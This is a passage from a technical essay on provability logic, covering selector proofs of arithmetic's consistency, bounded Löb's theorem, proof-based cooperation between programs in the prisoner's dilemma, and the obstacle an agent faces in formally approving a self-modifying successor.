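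The difference matters when consistency serves as a premise. *Provability of Consistency* (Artemov 2019) replies to a message from Anton Freund, who took Hilbert's programme to be less about consistency than about statements that every number passes a finite check. On his reading, the aim was to be sure that such a statement is true once abstract mathematics has proved it. An agent has the same need when it learns that there is a proof that its spaceship's controller never fails. For a claim A of this kind, Con(PA) and □A together imply A, but the list doesn't help until the agent has an actual derivation to apply it to.

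### When a selector proof exists

Gadsby found an exact condition for formulas F(x) that a finite calculation can decide for each x. PA proves

∀x □F(x) ↔ (Con(PA) → ∀x F(x)).

To prove the left-to-right direction, we reason in PA and suppose that PA is consistent and proves every case. If some F(x) were false, PA would prove its negation by calculation as well as F(x), contradicting its consistency, so every F(x) is true. The other direction uses the same two cases as Weaver's argument that PA proves ∀n □A(n) when ∀n A(n) is Con(PA). If F(x) is true, PA proves it by calculation, and if F(x) is false, the right-hand side implies that PA is inconsistent, so PA proves F(x).

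So PA has a selector proof of such a series exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then F holds of every number". When F(x) is ¬(x : ⊥), this statement becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which PA proves trivially. It is therefore hard to regard the existence of a selector proof of PA's consistency as evidence that PA is consistent.

The condition is harder to meet for other theories. PA has a selector proof that a theory W is consistent exactly when PA proves Con(PA) → Con(W), a result that Gadsby credits to Aleksandar Ignjatović. The condition fails when W is PA + Con(PA). If PA proved the implication, W would prove Con(W), because Con(PA) is an axiom of W, and Gödel's second theorem rules that out. Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire each pointed out this limit to Artemov in February 2019. It also means that PA has no selector proof for the series "n does not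 code a PA proof of □⊥", although PA proves every case.

PA does have selector proofs of consistency for some theories stronger than itself. One such theory is PA plus "slow consistency", the statement that IΣ_n is consistent for every n at which a certain function F_ε₀ has a value. This function grows faster than every function that PA can prove to be defined everywhere, so PA cannot prove that F_ε₀ always has a value, and slow consistency is weaker than Con(PA). Freund and Fedor Pakhomov constructed a selector for a slow form of soundness. It follows that PA also has selector proofs of consistency for the theories obtained by adding slow consistency repeatedly, along any ordinal below ε₀.

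Selector proofs also exist for series whose cases no quick calculation can settle. Goodstein's theorem is the best-known example. It concerns sequences that start with a number written in base 2, with the exponents in base 2 as well. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. By the theorem, every such sequence reaches 0, although the one that starts at 4 takes more than 10^100,000,000 steps. PA proves each case of the theorem but not the theorem itself. Gadsby lists the theorem and the Paris–Harrington principle from combinatorics among the statements with selector proofs. Logicians usually cite these two as natural statements that PA cannot prove. Anyone who accepts that PA proves its own consistency because the consistency statement has a selector proof should also say that PA proves Goodstein's theorem. That position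 is consistent, but it changes what "PA proves" means for many results besides Gödel's.

Selector proofs go only slightly beyond ordinary proofs in PA, and the difference can be measured exactly. PA has a selector proof that F_ε₀(x) always has a value, but not that F_ε₀(F_ε₀(x)) always does. Gadsby also compares selector proofs with infinite proofs in which ∀x A(x) follows from all the separate cases. PA's theorems correspond to infinite proofs with height less than ε₀ that are described by programs PA can verify. Selector proofs of a series correspond to infinite proofs of its generalisation with height at most ε₀.

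Adding a second selector doesn't give selector proofs of any more series. If PA proves that s(x) is always a proof that r(x) is a proof of F(x), then the series already has an ordinary selector proof, because PA proves that every instance of explicit soundness is provable. By contrast, Gadsby reports that for each number k, Kushida found a series for which PA proves "every case is provably provable" with k boxes, but not with fewer.

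*serial discussion*, a set of critical remarks on Artemov's proposal, objects that PA enriched with serial properties is no longer PA, since it has greater expressive and proof power. A message in the mailing-list thread *Provability of Consistency* similarly suggests that Hilbert would need such a "schematic" system to prove its own consistency, and not just PA's. The results above answer part of this objection, because selector proofs yield no new individual theorems, and PA can itself verify how to turn a selector proof into ordinary proofs of the cases. Any contradiction reached through selector proofs would therefore already be a contradiction in PA. The enriched system does more only in the sense that it counts a series as proved, where infinitely many separate theorems would be counted on the usual view.

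### Proofs that use ever more axioms

Lev Beklemishev asked Artemov in 2019 which consistency proofs Gödel's theorem rules out. Artemov (2025), in *Non-Compact Proofs*, answers with a distinction based on a result by Gadsby. A selector proof in PA is compact if PA can prove that all the proofs s(0), s(1), s(2), ... use only axioms from a single finite set of PA's axioms. Otherwise it is non-compact.

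Gadsby showed that a series F(0), F(1), ... has a compact selector proof exactly when PA proves ∀x F(x). If a selector proof is compact, the proofs of all the cases use axioms from a finite set W. PA proves that W is sound for formulas of any fixed complexity, so PA can conclude ∀x F(x). Conversely, a proof of ∀x F(x) uses finitely many axioms, and the proof of each case needs no others. So Gödel's second theorem rules out compact selector proofs of PA's consistency, but not non-compact ones. The selector above is non-compact because derivations with more complex formulas need more complex truth definitions, and proofs about those definitions use more and more instances of induction.

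An agent can therefore act on a general claim when a verified selector stays within a known batch of axioms. The agent could already act on a single report from a program that certified its axioms, and the selector extends this to infinitely many cases.

To support non-compact reasoning, Artemov imagines a solution to the twin prime problem that consists of a method and a proof that, for every n, the method produces a pair of twin primes above n. Mathematicians would accept this solution, and Artemov infers that they accept selector proofs. But the example doesn't distinguish selector proofs from ordinary PA proofs, because if PA proves that the method always outputs twin primes above n, then PA also proves that there are infinitely many. The two differ only when PA proves merely that, for every n, the method outputs a PA proof that such primes exist. It is less obvious that mathematicians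 would accept this as a solution without also trusting PA.

### Set theory, and theories that are wrong

Grobner extends the construction to other theories, including ZF, the standard axioms of set theory without the axiom of choice. He calls a theory T uniformly reflexive if some primitive recursive procedure takes any finite set of T's axioms and outputs a T proof that the set is consistent. For such a theory, the selector takes a derivation d, runs this procedure on the axioms that d uses, and extends the resulting consistency proof to a proof that d does not end in 0 = 1. PA and ZF are uniformly reflexive because both can define truth for formulas of limited complexity.

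Grobner sees a selector proof as intermediate between separate proofs of the cases and the sentence Con(T). It organises the individual checks in one procedure, but it does not let T prove their combined result. He does not present selector proofs as a challenge to Gödel.

His theorem also covers every extension of PA in the same language whose axioms a program can list, and Artemov makes the same claim. One such theory, PA + ¬Con(PA), proves both that some number codes a derivation of ⊥ from its axioms and that, for every x, s(x) is a proof that x does not code one. An agent reasoning in this theory could therefore obtain the same certificate as one reasoning in PA.

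Even an inconsistent theory has a procedure that produces a proof for every case. *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, Heck's second contribution to the discussion, shows that the weak theory IΣ₁ proves "every n is provably not a proof of 0 = 1" for PA + (0 = 1), and for every other theory that contains a minimal amount of arithmetic. Heck compares the weakness of this statement with that of Rosser's consistency statement.

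Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood him, because he had used this statement only as a technical notion and had rejected it as an account of consistency. Heck answered that Artemov's consistency proof is just an informal proof of the same statement. Heck is right as far as theorems of PA are concerned. The verifier proves that s(x) is always a suitable proof, which adds only the name of the selector to the statement that a suitable proof always exists. Anything more that Artemov's proof provides must come from how the selector works.

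### A selector that would work even if PA were inconsistent

Artemov tests his view with a selector p that nobody would accept as a consistency proof. Given x, p checks whether x codes a PA proof of 0 = 1.

- If x does not, p outputs the calculation that confirms this, written as a PA proof.
- If x does, p outputs the proof that x codes, followed by a short derivation of ¬(x : ⊥) from 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction.

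PA easily proves ∀x (p(x) : ¬(x : ⊥)). By definition, p therefore provides a selector proof of the whole list ¬(0 : ⊥), ¬(1 : ⊥), and so on, without a definition of truth. But if PA were inconsistent, p would convert a proof n of ⊥ into a proof of ¬(n : ⊥).

Artemov accepts that p proves the list but denies that it proves consistency. He requires a selector to come from a sound informal argument that the given derivation does not end in 0 = 1. Formalizing that argument then shows that it uses no principles beyond PA's. In the second case, p gives only what he calls a "fake proof". Grobner's definition has a similar requirement, that the selector go through the consistency of the axioms that d uses.

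In 2026 Artemov added that his opponents also depend on an informal judgement. They dismiss Rosser's consistency statement, which PA proves, because it doesn't express consistency, and they have no formal test for this. That is a reasonable reply to the complaint that selector proofs need informal judgement at all. But we can see that Con(PA) correctly describes derivations without assuming that PA is consistent, whereas to see that the argument behind s is sound, we have to accept PA's axioms, including the induction that proves every line of d satisfies Tr_n. Grobner's selector for PA + (0 = 1) also has the approved form, since it collects the axioms used and proves them consistent. We reject it only because we know that one of the axioms is false.

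Artemov also considers the objection that a consistency proof within T is pointless, since an inconsistent T would also prove its own consistency. He replies that the informal proof would fail then, and that the formal version replaces infinitely many derivations with a single finite certificate to check. Checking the certificate shows that PA proves the statement about s. Someone who doubts PA has no reason to believe that statement or the proofs that s produces. The 2024 paper says that the value of such a proof depends on how far we already trust the theory.

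A formal agent is in a worse position than a human reader because it can rely only on theorems. PA proves the same kind of sentence about the selectors s and p, and the agent has no informal sense of which one deserves more trust. When someone gives it an actual derivation, it can check whether the last line is 0 = 1 by reading that line.

### Weaver's program for Fermat's last theorem

Weaver raised a related difficulty years earlier in *The Semantic Conception of Proof*. A simple program can take four positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, calculate aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and compare the results digit by digit. Since Fermat's last theorem is true, the results always differ, so the program prints a correct proof of every case. If a proof of "for all x, A(x)" is just a construction that yields a proof of each case, then this trivial program is a proof of Fermat's last theorem.

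Artemov's definition avoids that conclusion because it requires a verifier. By Gadsby's condition, PA can verify that such a program always yields a proof only if PA proves "if PA is consistent, then Fermat's last theorem holds". Proving this implication would take real mathematics, and writing the program doesn't help prove it.

Weaver anticipated the extra demand and thought that it did not go far enough. He argued that recognising that a program can generate a proof of each A(n) means accepting that each A(n) is provable, but not yet accepting A(n) for every n. He added that a verifier removes the supposed advantage of the construction. People favour constructions because there may be no single argument that covers all cases, but the verifier is itself such an argument. Gadsby's results show that this last point is too quick for PA, since a single argument about proofs can exist where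 no single argument about numbers does. The first point still holds, because for checkable claims Con(PA) is exactly what PA would need to get from "every case is provable" to "every case holds", and PA cannot prove Con(PA).

A spaceship agent could still use a selector proof if it has to justify each step only separately. Suppose that before step n it must prove F(n), the claim that a certain process started at n will eventually stop. Suppose also that F has a selector proof, as Goodstein's theorem does. The agent runs the selector, checks the resulting proof, and takes the step without running the process. It can prove in advance that a proof will be available at every step, but it cannot prove in advance that the process will stop for every n unless PA proves ∀n F(n).

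If the launch requires ∀n F(n), the agent needs a further principle. Weaver's assertibility laws would take it from ∀n □F(n) to the assertibility of ∀n F(n), which is a sufficient licence under his box rule. Uniform soundness would give it ∀n F(n) directly. Artemov offers neither principle. Joseph Shoenfield's restricted ω-rule infers ∀x F(x) when a program lists proofs of all the cases, and Artemov says selector proofs are not a disguised form of this rule because they never conclude ∀x F(x). For the same reason, selector proofs add no theorems to PA, and his claim that they remove a logical barrier to self-verifying AI does not help here. Without the general conclusion, the agent is licensed to take every step of the flight but not to launch. Allowing it to draw that conclusion gives it Con(PA) immediately, but it then reasons in a stronger theory whose consistency sentence it cannot prove.

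## Proofs of limited length and agents that predict each other

Uniform soundness and Con(PA) are claims about all proofs, however long. A real agent will only deal with proofs up to some length, so it might be enough to trust those. □_k A means that some number codes a proof of A with at most k characters. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* counts characters instead of lines because a single line can be too long for any computer to store.

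For each fixed k and A, T proves □_k A → A, by the same two cases as for explicit soundness. Either one of the finitely many texts of at most k characters proves A, so T proves A and hence the implication, or none does, and T can check them all and refute □_k A. Phantom proofs can't make □_k A true, because their codes are non-standard numbers, which are larger than the code of any text of at most k characters. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because □_k doesn't satisfy D1. If the shortest proof of a theorem A has more than k characters, □_k A is false.

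### What bounded trust costs

A proof that checks every text is enormous. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are more than 10^169 texts of 100 characters, and 100 characters is short for a proof. PA has shorter proofs that use its partial definitions of truth, because a proof of k characters contains only formulas of limited complexity. In the 1980s the logician Pavel Pudlák studied how long a theory T's proofs of ¬□_k ⊥ must be, where ¬□_k ⊥ says that T has no proof of a contradiction in k characters or fewer. He found that for many theories the length is at most polynomial in k, and Grobner notes that this result covers PA and ZF. Pudlák's survey *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) reports a later improvement to a linear bound for certain finitely axiomatised theories.

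T's proofs ruling out contradictions of at most k characters cannot be very short either. Friedman and Pudlák showed that they need at least k^ε characters for some fixed ε above 0. Urquhart (2018), in *Convincing Edward Nelson that PA is consistent*, reports that Pudlák raised this lower bound in 1987 to k/(log k)², up to a constant factor, so the required length grows almost in proportion to k.

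The sentence ¬□_k ⊥ takes only about log k characters to write, since k can be written in binary. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) derives Gödel's second theorem from the gap between this length and the lower bound on the length of the sentence's proofs. If T proved Con(T), it could prove each ¬□_k ⊥ by substituting a value for k, which adds about log k characters. For large k, the resulting proof would be shorter than the lower bound allows.

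Trusting a stronger theory may require much longer proofs. Freund and Pakhomov (2017), in *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency*, recount Pudlák's conjecture that T has no polynomial-length proofs of the statements that T + Con(T) has no proof of a contradiction of length at most n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers a sceptic who accepts only some system weaker than PA, and only claims about proofs of feasible length. If conjectures of this kind hold, any proof she accepts will rule out only contradictions in PA that are much shorter than the proof.

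Bounded provability therefore saves the spaceship agent little work. When its assistant reports that A has a proof of at most k characters, the agent needs □_k A → A to conclude A, and the proof of that conditional may be longer than k characters. The agent saves more if it expects many reports. For any given k, PA can prove a single sentence stating that everything with a proof of at most k characters is true, and the agent can reuse this sentence for each report. But it has to choose k in advance, and its proof of the sentence may be longer than k characters, in which case the sentence does not cover it.

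### Löb's theorem with a length limit

T proves □_k A → A separately for each k. If one proof covers every k, Löb's theorem returns in a bounded form, which Critch proved in 2016. Let p(k) be a formula about a number k, and let f be a function that sets a length limit for each k. Suppose T proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k).

Then there is a threshold beyond which T proves p(k) for every k, again in a single proof.

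The theorem requires that T can represent computable functions, write k in about log k characters and use abbreviations. Let E(n) be a bound such that, whenever A has a proof of n characters, T needs at most E(n) characters to prove that such a proof exists. Then f must be computable and grow faster than E applied to any multiple of log k. Critch expects E(n) to be roughly proportional to n in a well-designed theorem prover, in which case f(k) = k grows more than fast enough.

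The proof follows Löb's but also tracks the lengths of proofs in characters. It uses a limit g(k) that grows faster than log k but slowly enough that E(g(k)) stays well below f(k). Every line is a theorem of T for all sufficiently large k.

1. S(k) ↔ (□_g(k) S(k) → p(k)). A version of the diagonal lemma supplies S.
2. □_g(k) S(k) → □_f(k) p(k). Given a proof of S(k), T can verify it in E(g(k)) characters. Combining the two by line 1 yields a proof of p(k) that fits within f(k).
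3. □_g(k) S(k) → p(k). From line 2 by the hypothesis.
4. S(k). From lines 1 and 3.
5. □_g(k) S(k). Line 4 has one proof for all large k. Substituting a particular k adds only about log k characters, so the result fits within g(k).
6. p(k). From lines 3 and 5.

A similar count for a single sentence A shows that T has a proof of □_k A → A that is much shorter than k only if A itself has a fairly short proof. The agent therefore cannot use a length limit to get a short proof that a long proof of A can be trusted.

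### Two programs that wait for each other

An agent can make the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, □A → A, true by following the rule "if I find a proof that I will do this, I do it". We can then use the theorem to predict what the agent will do.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. In Critch's version, both receive 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The players can also be programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself can achieve mutual cooperation, but if one copy has an extra comment in its code, both defect. A program that simulates its opponent never finishes if the opponent is simulating it.

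*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies a program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The paper first allows proofs of any length. In that case two FairBots cooperate with each other, though one might expect each to wait for the other and both to defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

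1. □B → A, and □A → B. PA can read this off the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). From line 1.
3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). From D1 and D2.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). From lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B. From line 4 by Löb's theorem.

So both cooperate, a result that Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) assumes that the theory is sound to infer from line 5 what the programs do. This assumption is unnecessary because line 5 guarantees that the proofs the programs look for exist, and the programs cooperate when they find those proofs.

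Two FairBots can cooperate even if their theories contradict each other. One that reasons in PA + Con(PA) cooperates with one that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA), because both theories include PA, which is enough to prove that both agents cooperate. Soundness matters because it protects FairBot from being exploited. Suppose the FairBot that reasons in PA + ¬Con(PA) meets an opponent that cooperates only if PA proves 0 = 1. FairBot's theory proves that the opponent will cooperate, so FairBot cooperates, but the opponent defects and FairBot receives 0.

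FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore design PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. FairBot would defect, but proving this requires proving that FairBot finds no proof that the defector cooperates. PA cannot prove any sentence unprovable in PA, since that would imply Con(PA). PrudentBot therefore uses PA + Con(PA) for this second condition, and it cooperates with FairBot and with itself. With Gödel's predicate, PA can prove that another program will act on a proof, but proving that the program will find none requires a stronger theory, such as PA + Con(PA).

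Critch's theorem extends the result to programs that always finish. Let FairBot_k search only for proofs of at most k characters, and let p(k) be the statement that FairBot_k cooperates with a copy of itself. Given FairBot_k's code, □_k p(k) → p(k) is provable for all k at once, so the copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch also covers different programs with different limits, provided that each extends its search by an amount that depends on the length of its opponent's code. If E is linear, this amount only has to grow slightly faster than the length of the code.

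### Cooperation under other notions of proof

The argument for FairBot uses self-reference and D1 to D3, but not the principle that whatever is provable is true. Without D1, T might prove that both programs cooperate even though neither program's notion of proof covers that proof. Without D2, a proof that both cooperate might not yield a proof that each does. n-provability has all three properties, but no program can search for everything that is n-provable.

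FairBot may not cooperate with a copy of itself if it uses a predicate for which Löb's theorem fails, such as Rosser's. Let X say that FairBot cooperates in this game. Then X ↔ □X, so X is a Henkin sentence, and Löb's theorem makes all such sentences provable for Gödel's predicate. Rosser's predicate and some others were attractive for self-trust because T proves their consistency statements. But this also makes 0 = 1 a Henkin sentence for them, so the equivalence does not guarantee that FairBots cooperate.

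James Payor found a way to restore it without D3. His lemma, which Critch published in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), states that if T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). From line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis.
4. □x → x. From lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). From line 4 by D1.
6. x. From lines 3 and 5.

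The proof of Payor's lemma needs no self-referential sentence from the diagonal lemma, although programs that satisfy its hypothesis still have to refer to themselves. To apply Payor's lemma to a group, let x be the statement that everyone cooperates. Each member cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it will. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) calls this property the group's trustworthiness. If every member proves □x → x, everyone cooperates, so the lemma's hypothesis holds. Critch estimates that the resulting proof of cooperation takes about 6 lines, compared with 18 for one that starts by proving Löb's theorem.

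For Gödel's predicate, T proves that □(□x → x) and □x are equivalent, by line 2 in one direction and Löb's theorem in the other. A member that checks the group's trustworthiness therefore behaves just like one that looks for a proof of cooperation. *Comparing Payor and Löb* (2025) points out that this equivalence depends on Löb's theorem, so the two methods can behave differently for other notions of proof. Payor later added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023) saying that his constructions may be closer to using Löb's theorem than he had thought.

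The lemma also holds for a Rosser predicate that satisfies D2, so a group that uses one cooperates, but its members are no longer safe. Suppose one member always defects. T then refutes x, and with Rosser's predicate this lets T prove ¬□ᴿx and therefore □ᴿx → x. The other members take this as proof of trustworthiness and cooperate with the defector. A commenter on Critch's post worried about this, noting that the members also cooperate if they can prove that no argument for cooperation exists. The worry is unfounded for Gödel's predicate, because T never proves ¬□x.

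A different rule, which Payor's comments on the post discuss, protects the Rosser agents too. The first program cooperates if it proves □A → B, meaning that if its own cooperation is provable, its opponent cooperates. The second does the same with A and B exchanged. Two such programs cooperate:

1. □B → □(□A → B). B implies □A → B, so this follows by D1 and D2.
2. □B → A. From line 1 and the first program's code.
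3. □A → B. By the same reasoning about the second program.
4. □(□A → B), and so A. From line 3 by D1. B follows in the same way from line 2.

These programs are also safe against a defector. Suppose the first program cooperates because it has proved □A → B. T can reproduce the program's run, so it proves A, then □A by D1, and then B. If T is consistent, it cannot prove B when the opponent halts and defects, so such an opponent cannot exploit the program. This argument is made from outside T and doesn't need D3, but proving inside T that the program is safe does.

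Researchers also hoped to extend Payor's lemma to agents with probabilistic beliefs. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* (2023) notes that Löb's theorem fails when "provable" becomes "probable", which removes the obstacle to self-trust but also the proof of cooperation. In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (2023), Kumar reads □x as "x has a probability above p" and claims that the lemma holds in a logic known to be consistent. His proof assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Abram Demski objected that this is false in that logic, because the sentence "this sentence has probability below 1" must have probability 1, although it is neither true nor provable. Kumar has since called his framing "somewhat confused", so the result remains in doubt.

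### The 5 and the 10

FairBot's good outcome depends on its default action. If two programs instead cooperate by default and defect only when they prove that the other will defect, the five-line proof about FairBot, with A and B now standing for defection, shows that both defect. An agent can also harm itself in this way without an opponent.

An agent may take either 5 dollars or 10 dollars, and it knows its own program and how the payments work. Let Q be the sentence "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent searches for a proof of Q. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. The program looks harmless, since Q would be an excellent reason to take the 5. But T proves □Q → Q:

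1. Suppose Q has a proof. Then the agent takes the 5 and gets 5, so the first half of Q is true.
2. The agent does not take the 10. "If I take the 10, I get 0" is then true, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
3. So Q is true.

By Löb's theorem, T proves Q, so the agent takes the 5. It also takes the 5 when its proof search has any sufficiently large limit k. The agent's code gives a single proof that □_k Q → Q for all k, so Critch's theorem applies as it did to FairBot_k. With a small limit, the agent may miss the proof and take the 10.

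A commenter on *Comparing Payor and Löb* says an agent shows "harmful fatalism" if it makes □x → x true for a bad x. Such an agent follows a prediction about itself instead of making a choice.

Explicit proofs, absolute provability or any other notion that ties proof more closely to truth would still allow the agent to accept Q, because the agent has a finite proof of Q and Q is true. Rosser's predicate blocks Löb's argument, but this only removes the guarantee that the agent will take the 5. Giving up D3 is not enough either. If the agent takes the 5 whenever it proves □Q → Q, then Payor's lemma gives the same result using only D1 and D2.

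The agent's mistake is to use "if I take the 10, I get 0" to predict what would happen if it took the 10, when that conditional is true merely because it doesn't take it. Payor makes a similar point about programs that use A → B to represent how their own cooperation affects an opponent, since this conditional becomes true when they defect. He also dislikes cooperation by Löb's theorem because he wants agents to see that mutual cooperation is possible and choose it.

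A different decision rule solves the problem while keeping both Gödel's predicate and the ordinary conditional. *Comparing Payor and Löb* describes an agent that looks for provable consequences of each action and takes the action whose provable consequence is best. Suppose it first looks for an action that provably leads to 10 dollars. It easily proves "if I take the 10, I get 10". If it instead found and acted on a proof of "if I take the 5, I get 10", it would take the 5 and get 5. T would also prove this by calculation, so T would be inconsistent. If T is consistent, the agent therefore takes the 10. It may still prove absurd conditionals about the action it rejects, but it acts only on a conditional whose "if" part it then makes true.

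This rule works when the agent can prove what its best action leads to. An agent that weighs uncertain outcomes has to estimate the results of actions it will reject. If it is already certain that it will not take the 10, the probability of a payoff given that it takes the 10 is undefined.

It is also unclear which facts the agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently. Critch considers two FairBots that run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment, so neither output has a causal effect on the other. If we hold one FairBot's cooperation fixed, the other would earn 3 instead of 2 by printing "defect". But a program that defected here would not be a FairBot, and its opponent would have read different code and found no proof of cooperation. Redefining □ would not settle whether the agent should imagine a different output from the same program or a different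 program from the start.

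## Approving a successor before its proofs exist

A FairBot has to predict one choice by an opponent whose code it can read. A program that builds a successor has a harder task, because the successor will act on proofs that nobody has found yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed this problem in 2013. Their agent may build a second agent, or rewrite its own code, only after proving that this will achieve its goal.

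The builder may be unable to predict what the successor will do, so it has to base its trust on more abstract facts about how the successor decides. Demski and colleagues recall that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this requirement the Vingean Principle. A builder that could run the successor's code in advance and check each decision would have little difficulty approving it, but would also have little reason to build it.

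### The step the builder cannot take

Let G say that the goal is achieved, and let C(n) be the sentence "if the successor takes action n, then G". The successor reasons in T and takes action n only if it has a proof of C(n). The builder also reasons in T and needs to prove "if I build the successor, then G". Weaver sets the argument out in roughly this way:

1. If I build the successor, it will take some action n.
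2. The successor takes n only if C(n) is provable, so □C(n).
3. C(n).
4. G. From lines 1 and 3.

Line 1 is easy to secure, for example by giving the successor a slow method that is known to work and asking it to look for a faster one. Line 2 describes the successor's code. Line 3 is the problem, because the builder doesn't know which n the successor will choose. The builder therefore needs □C(n) → C(n) for every n at once, which is uniform soundness for the formula C.

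Suppose T proves this. A proof of ∀n C(n) yields a proof of each case, so T also proves □∀n C(n) → ∀n C(n). By Löb's theorem, T then proves ∀n C(n). The builder can therefore take line 3 only if it can already prove that every action open to the successor would achieve the goal. In that case it wouldn't matter whether the successor proved anything before acting.

The same problem arises when success is a matter of degree. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent with a fallback policy, such as doing nothing, and a component that it does not fully trust. The component may suggest another action, but the agent takes it only after checking a proof that the action's expected utility (the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability) is at least as high as the fallback's. Anyone who believes T's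 theorems can see that this agent does at least as well as its fallback. The agent cannot use that argument to approve a successor of the same design, because the argument assumes that T's theorems are true. If T proved the instance of uniform soundness that the agent needs, by Löb's theorem T would also prove that the successor's fallback is the worst possible policy.

### Weaker theories for later generations

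The direct remedy is to give the successor a weaker theory. Fallenstein and Soares let T_0 be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, and let T_(n+1) be T_n plus uniform soundness for T_n. An agent that reasons in T_7 can take line 3 for a successor that reasons in T_6. That successor can build one that reasons in T_5, and so on. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T_0 and cannot justify another rewrite in this way.

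Starting at an infinite stage helps only a little. If the first agent reasons in T_ω, which combines all the finite stages, it can choose any T_n for its successor and so allow as many further rewrites as it likes. But it has to choose a finite number, because no infinite sequence of stages descends from ω or from any later ordinal.

Limiting the length of proofs has a similar effect. A builder in PA can approve a successor that also reasons in PA and ignores proofs above some length, but the builder's own argument may be too long for the successor to reuse.

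### Proofs received, reported and not yet found

Other notions of proof could help the builder without weakening the theory. How much they help depends on what the builder knows about the proof when it has to decide.

| | A proof the agent has received | A report that A has a proof | Every proof a successor might act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit soundness | Yes | No | No |
| Selector proofs | Yes | No | No |
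| Assertibility with the box rule | Yes | The agent may act on A but cannot infer it | Only if the successor has a stricter licence |
| Soundness schema for a weaker theory | Yes | Yes, if the proof is in the weaker theory | Yes, if the successor uses the weaker theory and the schema is uniform |

Explicit soundness lets the builder supervise a successor that submits a proof before each action. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin similarly proposes requiring a proof for every modification in programs that can inspect and modify themselves, which makes it possible to prove properties of the whole system. A builder limited to T can use this approach as long as it checks the proofs itself. If it leaves the checking to the successor, it must first prove that every action whose proof passes the check is good, which again requires uniform soundness.

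Weaver's assertibility covers a successor that reasons but does not act. He suggests forbidding the successor to act, which makes it a theorem-proving assistant whose reports the builder can use under the box rule. For a self-modifying program, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may change.

When a successor acts on its own proofs, the builder gets a weaker guarantee than the successor does. Suppose the builder accepts JG ("G is assertible") in place of G, while the successor must prove that its action leads to G. The builder knows that C(n) will be provable, so it infers that C(n) is assertible. By capture, it is also assertible that the successor takes action n. Together these give JG, so the builder may go ahead. But if the successor, like the builder, may act on a proof that its action leads to JG, the same reasoning gives the builder only JJG.

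In the interview with Muehlhauser, Weaver turns this into a finite chain. An agent that accepts G with nine J's in front can build a successor that accepts at most eight, which can build one that accepts at most seven. They all use the same theory, but the licence weakens with each generation. Accepting G with any finite number of J's in front does not avoid this loss. If the successor acts on "for some k, G with k J's", the builder can infer only that this whole sentence is assertible. The law for "there is" doesn't let it move the outer J inside, so the result isn't in a form the builder accepts.

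### Artemov's claim about self-verifying AI

Artemov wrote in 2026 that selector proofs remove a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves. He argues that logic doesn't prevent a formal system from verifying its actual derivations, since PA can prove its own consistency in his sense. He also argues that safe AI is now a matter of engineering, alignment and formal verification.

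The successor problem is a good test, because a builder in T can have a selector proof of exactly the principle it lacks. Take the series "if p codes a proof of C(n), then C(n)", with one sentence for each p and n. The two-case argument for explicit soundness supplies the selector, and T can verify that it always works. The builder then reasons as follows:

1. The successor will take some action n because it has some proof p of C(n).
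2. □(if p codes a proof of C(n), then C(n)). This is the selector proof.
3. □(p codes a proof of C(n)). T can verify any successful check.
4. □C(n). From lines 2 and 3.

The builder already knew line 4 from the successor's code. It still needs C(n), and the selector proof does not help establish it. Artemov's consistency proof fails in the same way. It shows that each derivation provably does not end in a contradiction, but the builder would need to remove "provably" for derivations that do not exist yet.

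Once the successor has found its proof p, a selector is more useful than a bare claim that proofs exist, because it yields a particular proof that an agent can use. But the builder must decide before then whether to approve the successor, when it doesn't yet have p to give the selector.

His claim is therefore correct for actual derivations, but agents could already verify those one at a time using explicit soundness. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's barrier concerns derivations that an agent must trust in advance. Selector proofs do not remove it, except that a compact selector proof lets a builder in PA approve a successor restricted to one finite batch of axioms. This is again the remedy of giving the successor a weaker theory.

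Artemov also applies his result to the Lucas–Penrose argument, which holds that human minds surpass machines because a consistent machine cannot prove its own consistency. In the successor problem, a designer who trusts T can still approve a successor that the agent cannot. This advantage does not depend on being human, since a machine that reasons in T plus uniform soundness for T can approve the successor too, and a human confined to T could not.

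### The button that nobody presses

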